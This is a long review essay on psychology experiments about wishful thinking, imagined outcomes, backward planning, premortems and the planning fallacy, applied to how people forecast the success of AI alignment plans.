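The best-known sceptics are Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), they asked people for the probability of drawing one of two colours from a grid or a jar of beads. People did not think a draw that would win them money was likelier than one that would lose it. In short stories about rivals, such as two firms bidding for a contract, making one rival more appealing did not make people think it more likely to win. Promising participants a prize if that rival won produced only slight evidence of an effect. Bar-Hillel and Budescu also offered prizes that depended on whether the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. They found no effect, but they also paid participants for accuracy in this experiment, which may have hidden a bias.

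They concluded that desire can affect which evidence comes to mind, but does not change how likely an outcome seems once the evidence is fixed. An experiment by Klein (1999) suggests that desire can also affect how people interpret the evidence they have. Participants stood to win $15 if a particular person won a ten-round contest. This raised their estimate of that person's chances only if they had first heard who won the opening round. Desire may have had an effect only when there was some evidence to interpret, though this is a single experiment. Either effect would be a problem for planners, who choose much of their own evidence and spend months interpreting it.

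Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup results*, tested for the effect again using football matches. They promised each participant money if a randomly chosen team won its next match. Participants rated that team's chances higher than did those who would be paid if its opponent won, which looks like desirability bias in a stated probability. But in a follow-up, the researchers drew attention to one team without promising anyone money, and people again rated that team's chances higher. According to the 2007 working paper, the two effects were very similar in size.

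A promise of money always draws attention to a team as well, so the effect might come entirely from attention and not from desire. The same criticism could apply to other experiments that use payments. However, attention alone can't easily explain why people in the 2010 card experiment predicted a mark less often when it would cost them a dollar than when it was worth nothing. The distinction may not matter much for a planning group. A group that spends a year on one future will both want it and think about it constantly, and either could raise the group's estimate of how likely it is.

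### Stronger wishes

A small cash prize may be too weak to show what strong desires do. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) therefore studied people who already cared about the result, asking American football fans to predict every game of the 17-week 2008 season. They paid the fans for accuracy and posted their earnings each week. The 386 fans in the final sample predicted wins for their favourite team 69% of the time, although those teams won only about half their games.

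Four months of feedback did not eliminate this bias. Fans' predictions for their favourite team tracked the results more closely as the season went on, but they were about as over-optimistic at the end as after the first month. Accounting for team quality, the bookmakers' forecast and how well fans knew each team reduced the bias only from 19 percentage points to 16.

Fans aren't randomly assigned to football teams, so some other difference between them could still explain the result. Massey and colleagues partly addressed this by asking half the fans each week how much they wanted their team to win. Fans were more optimistic about the games they cared about more. However, they answered after making their predictions, so some may have adjusted their wishes to match.

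Another objection is that fans name their own team out of loyalty, without believing it will win. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real*, offered 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting one game. Some predicted a game involving their favourite team, and others a game between two teams they felt neutral about. Among those predicting their favourite team's game, 81% picked that team when offered $5 and 76% when offered $50, a difference that could be due to chance. The bias remained among the 313 participants whose answers to four follow-up questions suggested that they believed their own predictions. Loyalty may explain a small part of the result, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

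The wish to avoid pain can be even stronger, and researchers can induce it in experiments. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann et al., 2024) reports five experiments in which participants had to identify visual patterns. They were less likely to correctly identify patterns that meant they might receive an electric shock or lose money. The effect grew when the patterns were harder to make out. Paying more for accuracy helped only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer, and the effect disappeared when the stakes were gains instead of losses. Misreading evidence is not quite the same as forecasting, but the result makes it harder to dismiss wishful thinking as a quirk of how people answer questions.

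### The dispute over optimism bias

Optimism bias is known largely from studies of how people see their own lives, and it need not come from desire. Weinstein (1980) asked college students to compare their chances of experiencing various events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought themselves more likely than others to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones, which can't be true of a whole class.

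Harris and Hahn (2011) argued that asking people to compare their own risk with the average person's can make a group look optimistic even when nobody is biased. Suppose that 5% of people will get a certain disease and that everyone knows whether they will. On a scale from −3 ("much less likely than average") to +3 ("much more likely"), 95 people in a hundred correctly answer −3 and five correctly answer +3. The group's average is −2.7, which looks like extreme optimism although every answer is right. Real people know far less about their futures, but the same distortion affects any rare event if they know something about their own risk. Krizan and Windschitl add that people may think harder about themselves than about others, which can produce a similar pattern even if wishes play no part.

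A second dispute is about whether people respond more to good news than to bad. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked people to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, told them the average risk and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was better than their own figure than when it was worse. Shah and colleagues (2016) objected that this need not be a bias. A smoker who puts her risk of lung disease at 30%, and correctly believes that the average is 20%, has no reason to change her estimate when told the average. Under the original method, this would count as good news that she ignored. Shah and colleagues showed in simulations that the method could make unbiased people look biased, and they found no optimistic updating in their own five experiments.

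Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied that the asymmetry remained after several corrections, including one for what people already believed about the average. Burton and colleagues (2022) then found a similar asymmetry for life events that people neither hoped for nor feared, which counts against the view that optimism causes it. On present evidence, critics of a success plan shouldn't rely on the claim that people generally ignore bad news.

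The football studies avoid these problems, because they ask about a single game and bookmakers provide an independent estimate of who will win. Forecasts for a whole league can also be checked by adding them up, since every win for one team is a loss for another. Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* describes a study by Bradley Love, Łukasz Kopeć and Olivia Guest in which fans' forecasts for their own teams added up to more than 300 wins, although a season then had only 256 games. Reporters for the sports network ESPN were also too optimistic, so professional knowledge did not remove the error. These results show that the forecasts were too optimistic overall, but not why. People may overrate a team because they want it to win, or just because they pay more attention to it than to its opponents.

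### From card games to planning

In these experiments, desire affected verdicts such as "this will work" more than it affected stated likelihoods. The two kinds of answer differed when the athlete was in second place. An ambitious success plan is in a similar position, since its writers may want it to succeed while knowing that it probably won't.

Professionals can be inconsistent in the same way. In a study of oil-exploration experts by Milkov (2020), cited by Park and colleagues, many experts predicted that a well would succeed even though they had put its chance of success below 30%. The study did not vary what the experts wanted, so wishful thinking may not be the reason. But it suggests that a reader who sees "we expect this to work" in a plan should ask for a percentage.

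It may also help to ask for that percentage before anyone has endorsed the plan. In *Not by desire alone*, Russo and Corbin (2016) asked 708 baseball fans which team they wanted to win and which they thought would win, varying the order. Some fans also did a puzzle designed to make them care about consistency. Among these fans, those asked first what they wanted became more biased, while those asked first for a forecast became less biased. It is unclear how much the order matters without the puzzle.

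Estimating likelihood as a percentage does not fully prevent wishful thinking. Desire, or something that comes with it, affected judgments of likelihood in the obstacle race and the World Cup study. People who have already announced a verdict may also choose a percentage to fit it.

The experiments differ greatly from AI planning in other respects. Most participants were students or online volunteers who spent a few minutes on each forecast, often with no more than a few dollars or a snack at stake. Alignment planners know far more about their subject and may have to defend their estimates to critics, which could reduce the bias. They also care far more about the result and rely on ambiguous evidence that they partly chose themselves, which could increase it. None of these experiments measures the net effect of these differences, so the size of the bias in a card game can't be used to correct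 a planner's estimate.

Planners may also have some control over the outcome, whereas most of these experiments deliberately gave participants none. If the head of an AI company badly wants a safety plan to succeed, the company is more likely to carry it out, so a higher estimate of that likelihood may be justified.

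## Experiments on imagining and explaining an outcome

The World Cup study suggested that people can overestimate how likely an outcome is just by paying attention to it, even if they don't want it. Picturing or explaining an outcome seems to have a similar effect, and the writers of a success plan do both for months.

### Imagining an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but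 they did not predict a better win-loss record. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the imagined result, which made no further difference.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. In both cases, participants came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Wishful thinking can't explain the arrest result, since few people want to be arrested. The same researchers found that people who imagined the benefits of cable television were more likely to subscribe than people who received an information packet about it. This change in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, because someone who imagines subscribing, expects to subscribe and then does so has forecast correctly.

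Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about a disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Imagining it made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. The students apparently treated difficulty in picturing the disease as evidence that they wouldn't catch it. A planner who struggles to picture a world with safe superintelligence could make the same mistake and underestimate how likely it is.

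### Assuming it is true for a moment

In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) describe an early experiment by Ross and colleagues (1977) in which participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients. They then explained why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as killing himself or contributing to the Peace Corps. Participants knew the event was hypothetical, but still thought the patient more likely to do whatever they had explained.

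*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments of this kind and proposes a common cause. To explain how something could happen, people temporarily assume that it does. They then check how well the assumption fits the evidence, which affects how they picture the problem, how they interpret what they know and what else they look for. By the time they judge whether it will happen, they have built a case for it and neglected the other possibilities. Koehler argues that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Backcasting is such a task, since it begins by supposing that the desired future has arrived.

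Hirt and Markman gave 307 students information about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, balanced to show no relationship between taking risks and doing the job well. Students who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters then estimated an average correlation of 0.65. Those who explained why risk-takers might make worse ones estimated −0.17, and those who explained nothing estimated 0.32. All three groups had the same information, so the differences in their estimates must come from the explaining.

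A question alone may start this process. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) argue that people overestimate the likelihood of an outcome when asked how likely it is under a stated condition, even if nobody asks them to imagine or explain anything. One of their examples is whether oil will rise above $85 a barrel if Iran stops supplying it. The question "If governments adopt this plan, how likely is it to work?" has the same form, so people's answers may be too high even before anyone has written the plan.

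### The simulation heuristic

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) suggested that people often judge how likely an event is by running something like a model of the situation in their heads. They may leave the ending open, or fix a target and look for a path to it from the present, as in backcasting. If they find a path easily, they conclude that the target is likely.

Kahneman and Tversky thought that a scenario seems convincing when each event follows naturally from the one before and nothing surprising has to happen. They added, from informal observation, that its plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on its number of links. If so, people will misjudge long plans. Suppose one plan has twelve steps, each with a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones did, and another has two steps at 60% each. The long plan's weakest link is much stronger, but its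 overall chance of success is 28%, against 36% for the short one.

They also studied which events people change when they imagine a different past, and found that people mostly removed surprising events and seldom added them. Students read about a Mr. Jones who died when a truck hit his car, and completed the family's thought, "If only...". When he had taken an unusual route home, 33 of 62 students put him back on his normal route. When he had taken his normal route but left work early, only 8 of 61 changed the route, and 16 changed the time he left. Nobody in either group suggested that he might have reached the junction two or three seconds sooner.

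Plans usually fail because of surprises. A planner may find one believable path to success, while failure could come in many ways, each too unlikely to be worth imagining. Kahneman and Tversky hypothesized that this makes people too optimistic about plans, but said that research was lacking. They also suspected that people give too much weight to dramatic turning points and too little to slow change. If they are right, a plan that depends on a summit and a treaty may seem more credible than one in which institutions gradually improve, regardless of which is more likely to succeed.

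### When more detail seems more likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people judge a forecast more likely when it includes a cause, even though adding a cause cannot make it more likely. In one experiment, they asked some students for the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and others for the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by the earthquake.

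They then tried similar questions on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group judged the chance that both the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations, and gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high. Adding a dramatic price rise to a question about a 30% fall in American oil consumption increased the estimate from 0.22% to 0.36%.

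Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. Perhaps the invasion story made a break in relations seem too likely. Or perhaps the forecasters who didn't see it failed to think of an invasion, so their 0.14% was too low even by their own beliefs. If so, the story corrected an oversight. Kahneman and Tversky had noted that a scenario can raise the estimate of its ending when the path to it isn't obvious. This point is the best defence of a success plan that makes readers more hopeful, but it supports a higher estimate only for the ending, not for the whole story.

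Tversky and Kahneman also found simple ways to reduce the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second group than the first. When students also had to estimate how many men were over 55, 31% made the mistake. Asking for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages cut the error rate to 25%, and doing both cut it to 11%.

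Their best-known example is a character sketch of Linda, a single, outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Most people ranked her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that such results come largely from ambiguous wording and disappear when people estimate frequencies. He and Kahneman, who disagreed, tested this together in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated that study with 1,032 people. The error appeared again for Linda, even when people estimated frequencies, but not for a second character, James. They found no support for the ambiguity explanation.

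The effect therefore replicated in a large modern study, but only for some material. Tversky and Kahneman had chosen problems likely to produce the error, and they warned that their results don't show how common it is. The replication used character sketches, so it supports the findings about world events only indirectly.

### Listing the ways something could happen

The steps of a plan are joined by "and", but some plans also list several routes to the goal, joined by "or", and this can raise estimates too. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" covers the same deaths as "natural causes", but people judge it more probable. In general, people judge an outcome more probable when it is broken into parts, and less probable when the alternative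 is.

People's estimates for two opposite outcomes tend to add up to 100%. When there are more than two outcomes, the total tends to be higher. Tversky and Koehler tested whether this happens because people take the mention of an outcome as a hint that it is common. They had participants take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit gave no hint about family size, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

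Suppose a reader gives an AI treaty a 20% chance. If asked about each route to a treaty separately, the same reader might give 10% to a treaty after an accident, 8% to one after an election, 7% to one after a scientific warning and 5% to one for any other reason, which add up to 30%. The higher estimate could be more accurate if the list includes a route the reader had forgotten. But a plan that describes three routes to success and sums up everything else as "otherwise we fail" will tend to make success look more likely than a plan that lists the failures just as carefully.

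Later experiments found exceptions. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas) describes a study by Sloman and colleagues (2004) in which people gave a lower estimate for death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than for death from disease in general. Naming untypical and rather weak examples seems to have drawn attention away from the common causes of death. Hadjichristidis and colleagues found something similar for time estimates. Students expected formatting a document to take less time if the question mentioned the quick jobs of adding italics and boldface. In another experiment, mentioning parts of a task that people would have thought of anyway made no difference. Whether a list raises or lowers an estimate depends on what is in it, and a timetable that spells out only the quick steps could come out too short.

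### Explaining a different outcome

The best-tested remedy is to have people explain another outcome too. In May and June 1993, Hirt and Markman recruited 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about baseball. They all read about the seven teams in one division, and most then explained how the Montreal Expos might win it. Some of these people also explained how another team might win. Everyone then estimated the Expos' chances.

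| What participants explained | Average estimate that the Expos would win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining an Expos win raised people's estimate of the team's chances by 23 points, and explaining a plausible rival's win removed most or all of that increase. People who had explained a Cardinals or Cubs win also ranked the Phillies higher, though they hadn't been asked about the Phillies, who went on to win the division. The second explanation had apparently reminded them that the race was open. Explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that everyone expected to do badly, didn't reduce the increase. A planning group may likewise get no benefit from writing an absurd failure scenario.

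The second outcome did not need to be a different result. In an experiment about a football match, students who explained both a narrow and a convincing win by the same team were no more biased than students who had explained nothing. Those students knew that the only alternative was a win by the other team, so the experiment doesn't show that writing two success stories is enough for an AI plan.

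The remedy also only returns people's estimates to where they started. The baseball fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance in a race of seven teams, which was probably already too high given that they ranked the Phillies about as highly.

Planners also face problems without a fixed list of possible results. In *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, Litchfield and Fan studied such open-ended problems and found that producing several explanations had benefits, including making people more willing to look for information before acting. But having several good explanations could also make people feel they needed no more data.

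### A detailed success scenario

A long success scenario combines most of the conditions that raised estimates in these experiments. Its writers assume success, look for a path to it and supply a cause for every event. The AI Futures Project has warned readers about this effect. The effect doesn't depend on the writers being hopeful, so a detailed story of AI catastrophe will probably seem too likely as well. A reader who has just finished either kind of story should try to explain a believable different ending before making any estimates.

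Writers can also use the health-survey results by asking about frequencies rather than how plausible the whole plan is. They can ask in how many of 100 futures governments sign the treaty, in how many they enforce it, and in how many they do both and the technical work succeeds.

We can be much less certain about the size of the distortion in a real plan. Hirt and Markman's baseball fans read for 15 minutes, wrote an explanation and gave their estimates immediately. A team that spends a year on a scenario might lower its estimate as it discovers obstacles and hears from critics, or raise it as it elaborates that one future. The effect does not necessarily fade quickly, since Hirt and Markman cite an experiment in which people remained more confident in a theory a week after explaining it.

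Expertise may give some protection. Explaining an Expos win swayed the baseball fans less the more they knew, but the professionals in Istanbul still rated the more detailed forecast as more likely. Philip Tetlock's scenario exercises with experts come closer to real planning than either study. For a particular AI plan, the most direct test would be to show a random half of a group of informed readers only the outcome, show the other half the full scenario, and ask both for a probability.

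## Experiments on planning backward from a goal

In the experiments on explanation, people supposed that something would happen and explained why, but they didn't have to plan it. Other experiments come closer to backcasting, because participants plan a task from its end back to its beginning. The results of two papers on this seem to conflict. Planning backward made people's forecasts more cautious in one paper, but made people more confident of reaching their goals in the other.

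### Four tests of planning direction

*Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) tested whether planning backward from a goal reduces the planning fallacy. Practitioners already recommended the method for uses ranging from homework to energy policy, but the researchers knew of no experimental support for it.

In the first study, 232 students imagined that it was 2 p.m. on a Saturday and they had a date at a fancy restaurant at 8 p.m. They listed every step they would take to get ready, using an online form that divided the afternoon into half-hour boxes. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three groups. Backward planners got a form that started at 8 p.m., with instructions to picture their steps in reverse order. Forward planners started at 2 p.m. and worked towards the date. The third group's form also started at 2 p.m., but its instructions did not mention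 direction. The students then predicted when they would start getting ready, when they would finish and how long it would take.

Backward planners expected to have the least time to spare, and the same was true in three further studies with other tasks.

| Task | Participants | Backward | Forward | No direction given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined date | 232 | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
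| Imagined essay, due in two weeks | 136 | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Students' own projects | 147 | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Online workers' own projects | 187 | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

The figures show how long before the deadline people expected to finish. On average, planning backward moved the predicted finish 0.39 standard deviations closer to the deadline, a modest effect. Planning backward didn't change how many hours of work people expected to do, so backward planners were probably allowing more time for interruptions, delays and other demands.

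Participants also rated whether planning had given them new insights, such as steps they would otherwise have missed, and how likely they were to run into obstacles. In the date study, backward planners scored 4.4 out of 7 for insights and 4.3 for obstacles, while the other groups scored about 3.8 for both. In the essay study, backward planners again reported more insights and thought their plans would be harder to stick to. The pattern was weaker for real projects, where students' ratings didn't differ on either measure and online workers' ratings differed only on insights.

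The paper reports average effects of 0.39 standard deviations for insights and 0.33 for obstacles. Both figures look too high, because the summary table seems to repeat the first study's results in the column for the fourth. Using the fourth study's own averages instead lowers them to about 0.35 and 0.27. The figure for finishing times hardly changes.

Backward planners may have predicted later finishes simply because they thought about the deadline first and anchored their estimates on it. Wiese and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt it is the whole explanation, partly because backward planners also expected more obstacles. That argument is weaker for the real projects, where backward planners did not expect more obstacles.

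### Were the later dates more accurate?

Two weeks after the online workers made their plans, 125 of the 187 reported that they had finished.

| Days before the deadline | Backward | Forward | No direction given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted finish | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Actual finish | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Average error | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Backward planners' forecasts were almost right on average, and their error was smaller than the other two groups' by a statistically significant margin. Wiese and colleagues conclude that planning backward made people predict later dates without affecting when they finished. But roughly half of the improvement came from backward planners finishing earlier than the other groups, and the rest came from their later predictions. Neither half was statistically significant by itself among these 125 people. Planning backward may therefore have corrected people's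 forecasts, helped them finish sooner, or both.

The comparison also leaves out everyone who had not finished or did not reply, so it doesn't cover people who missed their deadlines. In the last three studies the researchers asked how many days before the deadline people would finish, and in the third they excluded 17 students who expected to miss it. All three groups in every study were planning for success, so the experiments test the effect of the order in which people list the steps and can't show how assuming success changes a forecast.

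### More confidence in the goal

In *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) studied how the order of planning affects motivation. They ran five studies with about 300 university students in total, according to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*. Compared with forward planners, backward planners were more motivated, felt less time pressure, had higher expectations of reaching their goals and performed better on tasks relevant to those goals.

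Park, Lu and Hedgcock attribute the gain in motivation to clearer thinking about the tasks ahead, and found that this mattered most for goals that were complex to plan. The consultancy Allenvision reports that the results held for academic and career goals, whether participants made up their own steps or the researchers supplied them.

*Trying to Get Ahead?*, an Association for Psychological Science article about the research, gives a less flattering explanation. Someone who starts at the goal assumes that their efforts succeeded, whereas someone who starts from the present has to think about what might prevent success. The difference matters for alignment planning because a clearer view of the work may justify more confidence, but assuming success does not. The article's explanation fits poorly with the date and essay studies, in which backward planners expected more trouble than forward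 planners did.

Ünlü's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning* (2024), extended the research to planning an event one month or six months away. Planning backward again raised people's expectations of success and reduced time pressure, mainly for the more distant event. But it did not make their plans significantly clearer, and people found forward planning easier. Ünlü suggests planning forward for complex goals, but Park, Lu and Hedgcock found backward planning most helpful for those. This is only one thesis, but it suggests that people can become more confident without having a clearer plan.

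### How both results can be true

Suppose a student with an essay to write plans forward, expects to finish four days early and puts the chance of a good mark at 60%. After planning backward, the same student expects to finish three days early but puts the chance at 70%. These changes are consistent because the student has noticed that the library closes on Sunday, which delays the finish, and has worked out which sources to read, which improves the essay. A date that allows for delays may even make the goal seem more achievable.

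A planning group can similarly become more confident of success while accepting a slower timetable, so later dates in a plan don't necessarily mean that the group has more doubts about whether the plan will work.

Higher expectations may be justified, since backward planners in the motivation studies performed better. To tell whether expectations rose too far, researchers would need to compare people's stated chances of success with the share who succeeded. If forward planners say 60% and 60% of them succeed, while backward planners say 80% and 70% of them succeed, then planning backward has improved the results but made the forecasts less accurate.

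### The premortem and the 30% figure

A premortem also starts from an imagined ending, in this case failure. The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts it with an ordinary review, in which a team discusses what might go wrong. In a premortem, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and each member privately writes down every reason they can think of. The team then shares the reasons one at a time, and the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing software for military air-campaign planners. A member who had so far kept quiet used the premortem to point out that the software wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field.

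In an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, and many people have repeated the figure. Jason Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment counted reasons; it did not measure whether they were correct. A team that lists thirteen reasons instead of ten may have found three real dangers or made up three irrelevant ones.

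The premortem differs from an ordinary review by placing the failure in the past and treating it as certain. An experiment can separate these two differences by describing the failure as past or future and as certain or uncertain, which gives four versions of the question.

| | Failure is uncertain | Failure is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead | The project may fail next year. Why might it? | The project will fail next year. Why will it? |
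| Looking back | A year has passed and the project may have failed. Why might it have? | A year has passed and the project has failed. Why did it? |

The effect seems to come from treating the outcome as certain. The software company iDoneThis, summarizing the 1989 research, says that people produced reasons more efficiently, and often in more detail, when they thought of an outcome as certain. This fits Koehler's argument in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* that treating a hypothesis as true is enough to raise confidence in it. The finding also suggests that a success plan can have this effect without being written as a history of the future. "We will reach an agreement by 2030; how?" may prompt as many reasons for success as "It is 2031 and we have an agreement."

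### Imagining failure and imagining success

Later experiments measured how a premortem affects confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students each use one of five methods to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons, or its cons alone. The students then suggested improvements, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Nobody carried out the plan, so the study can't show which level of confidence was right.

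Gallop and colleagues (2016) used a scenario with something closer to a right answer, because it came from a real project that had run into serious problems its planners missed. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes and used either brainstorming or a premortem. An expert panel judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and these teams were also better at finding the risks that the original planners had missed. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only about twenty teams, but this is better evidence than a count of reasons.

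Unlike these two experiments, *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) included a group that imagined success. The 53 participants, all students, read a university's plan that responded to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely and explained why, others did the same for complete success, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the failure group than in the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

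This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that assuming success inflates confidence, but it is weak. Keysor and colleagues had fewer than twenty students in each group, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Students also have plenty of experience with password resets, so they may have found nothing new to say about why one would work.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, tested the same contrast with 2,345 people in four studies of basketball and fantasy football predictions, health goals and word puzzles. Participants who imagined failing were less confident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. But they tended to blame the imagined failure on luck, the weather and other things outside their control, rather than on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than other participants to act to improve their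 results.

An alignment group could make the same mistake by explaining its imagined failure with "a rival company raced ahead" or "the government did nothing". Both dangers are real and belong on the list, but they are easier to write down than "our method never worked". The leader can ask each member for at least one reason the group itself could have done something about.

### Puzzle plans by alignment researchers

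In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Raymond Arnold (2024) describes trying a planning exercise on three junior alignment researchers, one at a time. They played *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game that people normally solve by moving things around to see what happens. Arnold had them first write a complete plan, with a probability for each step, and then try to solve the level on the first attempt.

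All three decided that their level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. When the plan failed, they found another doubtful assumption and did the same. Each made three attempts, and all nine failed. If their probabilities had been right and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures would have been about one in 40,000. Only one lowered his estimate between attempts, to 60%.

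They believed in the last route left after ruling out only the others they had thought of. Ruling out every other route would have been a good reason to believe in it, because the level's designer had made sure there was a solution. Alignment planners can make the same mistake, and they also have no guarantee that a solution exists.

Arnold's exercise is suggestive, but it had no comparison group, and he chose a game full of counterintuitive rules. A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, seemed to do better. One of them solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given the plan a suitably low chance of working.

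The exercise isn't evidence against planning backward either. Arnold recommends starting from the goal in such puzzles, because the easiest pieces to move are often distractions. In an exchange with Arnold, Dmitry Vaintrob argued that the obvious lesson of such exercises is to avoid, if at all possible, having to solve a complicated problem in one go. For alignment, that would favour plans with several chances to find and correct mistakes.

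### Tasks with known steps

The students in the date and essay studies already knew how to get dressed and write an essay. Planning backward may have reminded them of steps they would have forgotten, but they didn't have to discover any new ones. Nobody yet knows all the steps to aligning a superintelligent system. A planner who works back from that goal will have to include the step "researchers find a method that works", and listing it in reverse order provides no information about how likely it is.

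Most of the tasks also depended mainly on one person's effort. In the motivation studies, planning backward could partly justify the confidence it created, because a motivated student works harder. But motivating the author of an AI treaty plan doesn't motivate the governments that would have to sign it, and a rival company may respond by speeding up. Wiese and colleagues say nobody knows whether their results extend to groups that plan together. They expect the benefit to be larger for distant projects, but their participants planned at most a month ahead, and even the distant event in Ünlü's thesis was only six months away.

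Backcasting also usually fixes the date in advance, as *AI 2040* does. A student who notices a new obstacle can predict a later finish, but planners with a fixed date have to lower their estimate of the chance of success instead. None of these experiments shows that planners would do this. A closer test would randomly assign teams to plan backward or forward for goals that need other people's agreement, such as passing a local law within a year. Each team would estimate its chance of success before and after planning, and the researchers would check how many of the laws passed.

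## Records of finished projects and the planning fallacy

Researchers have compared forecasts with outcomes for thousands of finished projects, from student essays to railways, and the forecasts were often too optimistic.

Kahneman and Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US military that they published as an article in 1979. They argued that planners rely far too much on the details of the case at hand and too little on the results of similar cases. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual storms, so a delay can be likely even if each problem is unlikely, as with the six-step plan. They thought wishful thinking sometimes contributed, but noted that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it.

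### Predicted and actual thesis dates

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their final-year theses. The students gave three dates: a best estimate, one assuming everything went as well as possible, and one assuming everything went as badly as possible.

| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
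|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 49% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, a week longer than their worst-case forecast. Even this average is too low, because it leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. But students who predicted later dates generally did finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. A planner's judgment that one project will take longer than another may therefore be useful even if both predicted dates are too early.

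In a second study, students were on average 74% sure of finishing their academic projects by the dates they gave, but finished only 37% of them by then. Telling some students that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so the students probably weren't just trying to look efficient.

### Why people set their past aside

Most people know that they have been late before, but Buehler and colleagues suggest three reasons why this doesn't help them predict better. Predicting makes people think about the future, they can't easily tell which past tasks are similar enough to count, and they explain past delays in ways that make them seem irrelevant. For example, an academic who got no work done last weekend because the in-laws visited will expect to be productive on a weekend without visitors.

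The researchers asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about problems that might arise. The students also saw their own past delays as more temporary, and more specific to one project, than their friends' delays.

Reminding people of their past was not enough to correct this. In another experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial. One group first recalled when they usually finished such assignments, which was about a day before the deadline. Another group also worked out the date this implied for the tutorial and described how they might end up finishing it on that date.

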